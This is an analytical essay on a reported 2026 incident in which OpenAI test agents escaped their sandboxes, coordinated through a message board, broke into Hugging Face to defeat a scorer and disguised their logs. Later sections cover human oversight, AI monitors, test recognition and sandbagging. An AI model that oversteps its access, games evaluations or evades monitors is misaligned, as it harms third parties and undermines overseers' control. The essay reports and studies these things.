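OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a given weakness to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data, called a *flag*, as proof. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. It had turned off safeguards that protect its public products to measure the most its models could do. It also let some agents reason for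 far longer than any customer can. An unreleased research model did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to training, two months before the attack, when an agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get online, failed, and happened to leave a file in a shared service that agents used to install software. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking whether anyone had a file it needed.

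| 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–13 | Left notes in the shared service, found each other's notes and replied | No known response |
| May 26 | Reached the internet | Around this time, a team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access, but no wider response followed |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the shared service | Traced an alert to the cybersecurity test and advised that the run need not stop |
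| July 4–6 | Used the service so heavily that it crashed | Took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt it, which also erased the notes |
| July 7 | | Restarted the cybersecurity tests |
| July 8–10 | Set up a new message board, got online again and found leaked Hugging Face passwords | Did not notice |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 17 | Were by now trying to get into OpenAI's own network | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach it had just announced affected OpenAI's data |
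| July 19–21 | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Followed up an alert, stopped the tests, connected their own models to the breach and announced it |
| July 23–25 | | Shut down that family of models and stopped all training of the main one |

Staff saw part of the problem at least three times in six weeks. The people who investigated on June 27 knew that agents were using the service as a message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the crash a week later did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. They treated the crash as a break-in to one piece of software, repaired the software and started again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

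Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, three outside researchers who worked for or with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had used the July message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so probably no more than about 6% used the board.

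Most of the discussion on the board came from agents whose tasks no model had ever solved. These tasks made up 198 of the 898, but 93% of those that agents discussed.

*Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked on any task. But they had concluded from a published paper about the test that the automatic scorer would also check how each agent got its flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this check worked, so that they could fool it. News reports often described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, which the agents already had. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents got their flags, so they could have passed by handing them in on the first night.

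The agents also organized themselves. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the group information. Many worked on disguising their records. Wijk and colleagues found successful small-scale disguises in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors read, and that the agents made little effort to deceive human reviewers. Both statements could be true if they concern different records.

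OpenAI describes one agent that paused, writing that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization and continued. Other agents called the intrusion unethical and left, and a few tried to sabotage the transfer of private data.

Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI did not stop it. The attack died down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why so many ended then. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion on its own. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and announced that an AI agent system was responsible, without knowing whose. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents after staff following up the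 separate alert found Hugging Face passwords in the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the passwords while dealing with the break-in.

The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and taken full control of at least one. They obtained internal passwords and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and stored material in a user's account at another company that OpenAI has not named. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or its products.

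OpenAI wrote that "this incident should never have occurred". It already had monitoring software that reads models' written reasoning, but had not run it on these tests. It later ran the current version on the records and concluded that the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents.

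### Two readings of the same events

On September 21, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel considers the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings so far and believes that all three factors for loss of control were present together. On October 6, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and Petter Ericson replied that the panel had described corporate misconduct as misalignment. The two sides disagree about less than their headlines suggest.

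Tucker and colleagues argue that the system did not fail. In their view, harmful shortcuts were the logical result of OpenAI giving agents a fixed goal, leaving them no legitimate way to reach it and enforcing few norms. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* quotes Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, who similarly said the model "was doing what it was asked". By contrast, Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the incident a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators did not intend.

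These accounts have more in common than their proponents acknowledge. In each, the agents were trying to get a passing score, while OpenAI wanted an honest measurement. A system that pursues something other than what the people responsible for it want is misaligned in the ordinary sense, even if bad incentives fully explain why. Norbert Wiener's war-planning machine is misaligned in the same way, since it does what it was built to do and wins on points, but loses the country.

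The agents worked for days to get around a check that didn't exist, which is good evidence that they were pursuing something. Their actions followed what they had read about the scorer, not how it worked. This behavior fits a system that steers toward an outcome using bad information better than one that simply repeats whatever earned rewards in training. Training did contribute, though. OpenAI found that probing for forbidden routes had sometimes earned rewards during training and had become more common as training went on.

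But the goal may not have been deeply held, since the models' behavior could change greatly with their setup. OpenAI later measured how often models tried to compromise outside systems during the same test, and found that the rate could drop more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the software and instructions from its public products.

The two sides also disagree about describing AI agents in human terms. The panel explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behavior and did not imply humanlike minds. Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel didn't follow its own warning, for example when it compared the agents' reasoning to a pattern from human psychology, or wrote that agents willingly accepted a risk for the good of the group. They think an agent's written reasoning reflects only what text is plausible given its training and the situation, so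 nobody should infer intentions from it.

They are right that a written reason doesn't prove a motive. One model wrote "OH MY GOD!" on finding other agents, but a model trained on human writing may produce those words without any excitement. Still, the reasoning helped predict what the agents would do next, so monitoring software that read it could have raised the alarm. "Willingly" is harder to defend than "cheat", which does little harm here because it is only a shorter way to say "got credit by a route the test's designers had ruled out".

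Their other complaint about language is that it can hide who is to blame. A sentence such as "agent activity caused the service to fail" omits the company that left the agents running. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had already made this criticism of the panel's preliminary report in July, while praising one line in it that named design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. In the September brief, the panel also traced the agents' behavior to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", in the same passage as its warning about language.

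The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes closest to its critics on whether ordinary security would have been enough, calling neglected cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" of the incident. Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) reported that security experts think established controls can largely manage such agents, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree. But researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) thought better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

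The experts seem right about this incident. Stricter isolation, the monitoring OpenAI already owned, or a decision on June 27 to stop the run would probably have prevented the breach, although keeping software up to date would not have been enough, because the agents used previously unknown weaknesses. It is less certain that such measures would work every time. If 1,000 of 20,000 agents would otherwise break out, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten, and in July a single agent found 14 leaked passwords and posted them for all the others to use. The panel worried more about agents that understand the safeguards and plan around them. Studying the agents in this incident can't settle that concern, because they met so few safeguards.

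The panel made no recommendations on remedies. It reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards, and noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognize every pattern. It mentioned making companies pay for the harm they cause, but listed difficulties, including proving causation and handling losses too large for one firm. Tucker and colleagues, who want companies held liable, think the panel neglected liability in favor of technical fixes. A government could adopt both sets of measures unless it had the money or political will for only one.

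The critics distrust the panel as well as its brief. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) had asked how the panel secured its independence, in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. Four days after the brief appeared, Ahmed (2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*. These ties are a reason to check the brief against its sources, which were mainly the two companies' disclosures and METR's investigation.

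Wijk and colleagues acknowledge several limits to METR's investigation. They relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the transcripts. OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing. They also say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

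### Other incidents at AI companies

Before the Hugging Face breach, METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's August report added more cases. In one, an agent in training had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took full control of the computer, changed the time and earned a reward for it. In another, on July 19, agents running a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the shared service.

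*The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* cites a Reuters report that an agent in internal testing left notes on how agents could free themselves from their constraints, and that monitoring systems became disconnected in separate tests. It was unclear whether either episode was related to the attack on Hugging Face.

The Decoder reported, citing METR, that Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which its agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and to investigate what caused the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers.

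These cases make it harder to explain the July breach as a lapse at one company. They otherwise do little to favor either explanation, because several companies may have supervised their agents badly or used training methods that teach agents to work around obstacles, and a company could easily have done both.

### How official judgments changed during 2026

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* concluded that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026) reported the UN panel's July finding that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions, along with evidence of cases in which they already hadn't. OpenAI wrote on August 26 that "today's model capabilities present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents".

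The February judgment is most outdated on capability. In July, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown weaknesses and broke into another company's live systems with no person directing them. The test made this somewhat easier because it ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. But OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-weight ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

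However, the February report defined loss of control as very costly or impossible to reverse, so the July incident doesn't qualify. OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day it investigated the alert and shut down the models within days. By the panel's looser definition, which includes losses that people can reverse, OpenAI lost control for about 12 days, mostly without knowing it. No official body has announced that present systems could escape permanently. The panel did not estimate how likely that is or when it might happen, and it declined to treat the uncertainty as reassuring. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, went further in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, calling the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

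### What evidence would separate the two readings

Stamos's description, "doing what it was asked," fits fairly well if OpenAI's instructions only told the agents to get the flag. If the instructions also ruled out touching outside systems, then the agents disobeyed and the description is wrong. OpenAI could clarify this by publishing the instructions. The agents' reasoning already counts somewhat against the description, since several wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task and then joined it.

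Researchers could also repeat the test, changing one thing at a time. For example, they could give agents the same impossible tasks but let them report a task as impossible without losing credit. If nearly all of them do so, the test's design explains most of what happened, as Tucker and colleagues believe. If many still look for a way around the rules, training has left them with a goal that persists without the incentive. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely, so researchers would need to test the July model, which OpenAI has locked away but still has, as well as its successors.

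Testing each new generation of models against the same good standard of security would address the panel's concern most directly. If breaches remain rare as models become more capable, companies mainly need to do what they already know how to do. If breaches become more common, good conduct by companies will not be enough, at least with present methods. Researchers would have to account for the possibility that models may recognize the test, which was also a weakness of the staged experiments.

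Whether OpenAI behaved badly depends on what its staff knew and why they continued, which these experiments can't show. Someone would have to read their messages from late May to July 7 to find out who could have stopped the tests, what the consequences of a delay would have been, and whether anyone objected. Keeping to the schedule after seeing the danger would be worse than making a mistake with no reason to expect trouble. OpenAI excluded its handling of the incident from what it asked Wijk and colleagues to examine, and is reviewing that itself.

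## Whether people can still check and stop AI systems

OpenAI's staff had the authority to stop their cybersecurity tests in July, but did not use it until after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Governments and campaigners who ask for human oversight assume that the person in charge can also understand what an AI system is doing, judge whether it is acceptable, and intervene in time. Psychologists and engineers have studied people in this position for decades, often in cockpits and hospitals, and much of what they found is discouraging.

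### What AI agents could do by late 2026

METR expresses an agent's ability as a *time horizon*. It times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to the agent. The agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR predicts the agent has a 50% chance of completing. The agent usually finishes much faster than a person.

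In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. It added longer tasks in November. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

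Most of these tasks have answers that a computer can check. In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also tested work that depends on judgment. They asked models to design new evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models came much closer than those of a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees. Faisal also cites the writer Ramez Naam, who used companies' internal data to estimate how long a real assignment could be before models fell below 80% success. The estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16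 at OpenAI, compared with the roughly five and eleven hours that METR's trend suggests.

An agent with poor judgment can still be hard to supervise, because a reviewer may have to reconstruct a week of expert work to find the one bad decision in it.

Some agents can also get past the barriers around them. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although nobody had planted a way in.

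### Checking what nobody could find

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Together they did about 880,000 hours of work, which a mathematician would need 440 years to follow at the agents' pace, working 2,000 hours a year.

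Nobody has to do this, because the solution has a *formal proof*, an argument written so precisely that a computer can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The program that checks the steps can be small enough for experts to inspect, and its result doesn't depend on who found the proof or why. People still need to read the definitions and the final statement to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one mathematicians wanted, but that is far less work than following the proof.

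So people can check some results that were much too hard for them to find. But a formal proof needs an exact statement of what counts as success, and most work has none. Nobody can write one for a fair benefits policy, a promising job applicant or a research idea worth a year's effort. Software is in between. Engineers can prove that a program has a property they have specified exactly, but ordinary tests only show that it gave the right outputs for the inputs tested.

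An automatic score can also reward cheating. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, on METR tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its own cybersecurity evaluations. Someone therefore has to check how an agent got its answer, even when a computer scores the answer.

### What happens to people who supervise machines

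*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students flew a simulated aircraft while watching its gauges. Some had a computer aid that pointed out problems, and the researchers told them that the gauges were always right but the aid was not. When the aid missed a problem, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

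Professionals make the same mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
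| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the scans for which the system's suggestion was wrong. A hospital would soon stop using a system that was wrong about 30% of scans, so these exact numbers may not carry over to real clinics. But a more accurate system isn't necessarily easier to supervise, because it encourages the complacency that the NTSB saw in Uber's safety driver.

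Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve on the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is evidence against the hope that human oversight will become more valuable as AI improves. But most of these experiments measured average accuracy, and an overseer who makes many small decisions slightly worse could still be worth having if they prevent one disaster.

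Governments have mostly written their rules without this evidence. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal and technology scholar Ben Green, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by public agencies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off on it. He wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate before they adopt it, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works.

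There are fewer studies of people supervising AI agents, and they are more recent. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic analyzed how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. With experience, people seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which may be a sensible use of their attention. The figures don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

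Anthropic has also reported that Claude Code's users approve 93% of its requests for permission. Users may be approving requests without checking them, or they may be judging correctly because about 93% of the requests are fine. To find out which, a researcher would have to insert some bad requests and count how many of them users refused.

### Ten reviewers and 10,000 decisions

Even attentive reviewers have time to check only a limited number of decisions. Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to decide claims and employs ten people to review its decisions. At 12 minutes per decision, each person can check 40 a day, so the team can check 400.

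| Decisions a day | Share ten reviewers can check | Reviewers needed to check all | Time for each if ten people check all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100% | 10 | 12 minutes |
| 1,000 | 40% | 25 | 4.8 minutes |
| 10,000 | 4% | 250 | 29 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.4% | 2,500 | 3 seconds |

If the insurer grows from 1,000 decisions to 10,000 without hiring, it can still truthfully say that people review its AI system. It could even say that a person approves every decision, if reviewers spent 29 seconds on each one.

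*Sampling* is the cheapest remedy, and it works well for mistakes that are common, small and reversible. If 2% of the 10,000 decisions are wrong, a random sample of 400 will contain about eight wrong ones, enough to alert the insurer to a problem. But the other 192 wrong decisions take effect that day. If reviewers find no errors in the sample, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 75 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong. And if one decision a day is disastrous, reviewers have a 4% chance of seeing it, so on average they'll find the first one after 25 days.

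*Using AI to check AI* makes it possible to check every decision. Anthropic built a program that screens Claude Code's actions so that users don't have to approve each one. In Anthropic's tests, the program wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Suppose the insurer's monitor did equally well, and 20 of the 10,000 decisions were harmful. It would flag about 17 of them, along with about 40 harmless ones. Ten reviewers could easily check all 57, whereas a random sample of 400 would contain fewer than one harmful decision on average.

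At a million decisions a day, the same monitor would let 340 harmful decisions through and flag about 5,650 decisions for review, fourteen times what the reviewers can handle. The monitor's error rates might also get worse if the system tried to avoid detection. In *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (2025), Neil Kale and colleagues found that AI monitors became much less reliable when agents knew about them. Human reviewers helped most when they saw only cases that a monitor had already flagged, which raised the share of misbehavior detected by about 15% with few false alarms.

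A Swedish trial suggests how much well-designed human oversight can achieve. Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to AI-supported screening, in which one radiologist read every scan and a second read only those the AI rated riskiest. Screening detected 244 cancers in the AI-supported group and 203 in the other, and AI support reduced radiologists' reading by 44%. Biopsies later showed who had been right about the suspicious scans, but people reviewing an AI agent's work often get no such answer.

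METR usually takes at least one or two weeks to evaluate an AI model carefully, including time to repair broken tasks. It collects about 1,000 runs per model. It uses AI models, keyword searches and staff review to find signs of cheating, and then several people examine each flagged run.

*Narrower permissions* reduce the number of decisions that need a person. The insurer could let its system pay claims up to $500 and send larger claims and all refusals to people. If this left 300 decisions a day, the ten reviewers could check every one. The system could still pay out $4.85 million a day in bad claims of $500 or less, so the insurer would also need a daily limit on total payments. Such limits make the system less useful, and they work only if the system can't get around them. The simulated network that OpenAI's models broke into followed many recommended security practices, according to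 *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

### When a model recognizes the test

Since reviewers can't check everything a system does in use, companies and governments rely heavily on testing it first. They assume the system will behave the same way afterwards, which is riskier now that models often recognize tests. Bengio and colleagues warned that developers could miss dangerous capabilities as a result.

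In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In April 2026, AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

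If models get better at recognizing tests, their test results can improve even though their behavior in real tasks hasn't changed. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but only 1% of tasks it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 80% of tests, researchers will measure a rate of 2.8%. If its successor misbehaves at the same two rates but recognizes 95% of tests, they'll measure 1.45% and may conclude that they have nearly halved misbehavior.

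A model's success on a test of ability is easier to interpret than its failure. If a model breaks into a difficult network, it has shown that it can, whether or not it knew about the test, but if it fails, it may be unable to or may be *sandbagging*, which means underperforming on purpose. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found in 2025 that some models could sandbag when told to, but it had not caught any doing so intentionally in its own test runs. Its methods for detecting sandbagging may become less effective as models improve.

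Researchers can look for evidence elsewhere, such as in the reasoning a model writes while it works. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, drew on 25 interviews with experts and concluded that existing methods largely work on today's systems, but it identified more than twenty ways they could stop working. For instance, developers may build models that reason entirely in internal numbers instead of readable text, which would remove one of the best current sources of evidence. AISI also warned that some of the loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because many developers don't routinely track the properties that oversight depends on. The experts disagreed about how much to conclude from tests that tempt a model to misbehave, and about whether it would be enough to watch a model's actions without knowing its reasoning.

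Companies also control the evidence that outsiders need. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic wanted to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on the missing evidence, but readers can't check those parts.

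### Stopping a machine in time

A person who correctly judges that something is wrong must still be able to stop it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from safety engineering that treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller, which can be a person or a machine, needs accurate information about the process it controls, a correct idea of how that process works, and commands that take effect. Barrett and colleagues point out that control can fail even if every component does what its designers intended.

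The trading firm Knight Capital lost control of a fairly simple program in 2012. A technician installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. When the New York Stock Exchange opened on August 1, that server started running an old function that kept sending orders even after they had been filled. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, it turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 45 minutes. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began, but the emails weren't designed as alarms and nobody acted on them. Engineers then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made them run the old function too, and Knight lost over $460 million.

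The engineers had full authority to intervene, and did. They made things worse because they misunderstood what was happening, and they had no written procedure for disconnecting a faulty system from the market.

In 1993, two pilots landing a Lufthansa Airbus in Warsaw understood the situation well enough but couldn't make their commands take effect. They landed on a wet runway with the plane tilted slightly because they expected a crosswind, and the left wheels touched down about nine seconds after the right. The pilots wanted to brake, but the software, as designed, blocked reverse thrust until it sensed weight on both main wheel assemblies, because reversing the engines in the air can cause a crash. The plane ran off the end of the runway into an embankment, and two people died.

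Neither machine resisted human control. Knight lost control of its program for 45 minutes even though the program was running as coded. An AI agent that copied itself or hid its actions would add to these difficulties. A circuit breaker that stopped trading automatically when losses reached a set amount might have helped Knight's engineers, because nobody would have had to understand the fault first.

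### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns human oversight into a legal requirement for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess benefit claims. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong;
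- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it safely to a halt.

The duty falls on companies and agencies, and a person overseeing the system does not break the law by being fooled. The provider has to design the system so that people can do these things, and under Article 26 the organization that uses it has to assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so Article 14 would not have covered tests like OpenAI's even if the company had run them in Europe.

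People can probably meet some of these demands. Designers can provide a stop button, and a manager can give a caseworker real authority to overrule a recommendation. These measures help most when decisions are few and reversible and the overseer has information that didn't come from the machine. Stopping the system is harder if the organization can no longer work without it, as in the imaginary benefits office.

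The demands on attention and understanding are much less realistic. Article 14 names automation bias, which is more than most policies do, but it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent it. For systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, the article normally requires two people to confirm each match separately. This could help if they do work separately, but if both see the machine's answer first, they may both accept it. Overseers of general-purpose models also have to understand limits that the developers are still discovering.

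The article doesn't specify how many decisions a person must check or how many errors they must catch. An insurer whose ten reviewers see 4% of its decisions might comply, depending on how a regulator interprets "effectively overseen". A regulator could settle the matter by measuring how many errors reviewers catch. Airports test screeners this way, adding the image of a weapon to an X-ray of an ordinary bag and recording whether the screener notices. The insurer could put 50 known mistakes into its reviewers' work each month and report how many they caught.

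## Who must act, and whether competition lets them

Anyone with a duty to prevent a loss of control over AI probably also has competitors, and may fairly ask what good it does to be careful alone. An insurer that plants 50 known mistakes in its reviewers' work each month, to test whether they catch them, has to pay for the test, and a rival that skips it can sell cheaper policies. AI developers face the same pressure with far more at stake.

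### Who could prevent it

A hospital that deploys an AI agent decides what the agent can access, and can take that access away. But the hospital can't retrain the model, and it sees only the test results the developer chooses to share. It also can't prevent an accident that happens before anyone outside the developer uses the model, as when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July.

The developer's own staff know much more, and they can object, refuse, report what they see or resign. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July statement called Pacing the Frontier, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately.

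In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when needed. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

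Resignations seem to have some effect. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) listed them among the events before OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. But whether leaving helps also depends on who takes the job next. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff decided the cybersecurity tests did not need to stop, and a more worried person on that shift might have prevented the breach. The case for leaving is therefore strongest for people whose work mainly makes models more capable, and weakest for those who can halt a run.

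Developers have the most direct control, and they have sometimes used it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. The company also slowed the release of its Astra model because of potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had just said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Less than a month later, OpenAI had launched Astra. It may have finished its safety work in that time, but such a short delay doesn't show that a company can hold back for long while its rivals continue.

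Only states can bind every developer in their territory, including those unwilling to be careful. The European Conservative's *Top Scientist* (2026) reports that Stuart Russell, speaking at the New Delhi summit, called it a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies play "Russian roulette" with every human being. He argued that company heads understand the danger but can't disarm alone, because their investors would dismiss them. This somewhat understates their freedom to act. Altman kept his job after OpenAI's pauses, though nobody has tried a year-long pause.

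### Two versions of the race

Two tables can show when competition makes restraint irrational. Companies A and B each choose to hold back or race. In each cell, the first number is how good the result is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

Suppose neither company worries about losing control:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

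Suppose two competitors, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

Now suppose that a company racing alone fears losing control of what it builds, so that winning is worth only 2:

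| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by holding back if B does, but it still does better to race if B races. This is called a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same.

A belief about risk can by itself lower the prize for racing from 4 to 2. Suppose a racer who loses control would lose 20 points. An executive who puts the chance of that at 10% subtracts 2 from the prize, while one who puts it at 1% subtracts only 0.2 and is still tempted to race. The temptation disappears at 5%. Two executives with identical values may therefore have different duties. The unworried one needs a reason not to exploit a rival's restraint. The worried one has no wish to exploit it, but has a duty to find out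 whether the rival will hold back and to show that their own company will.

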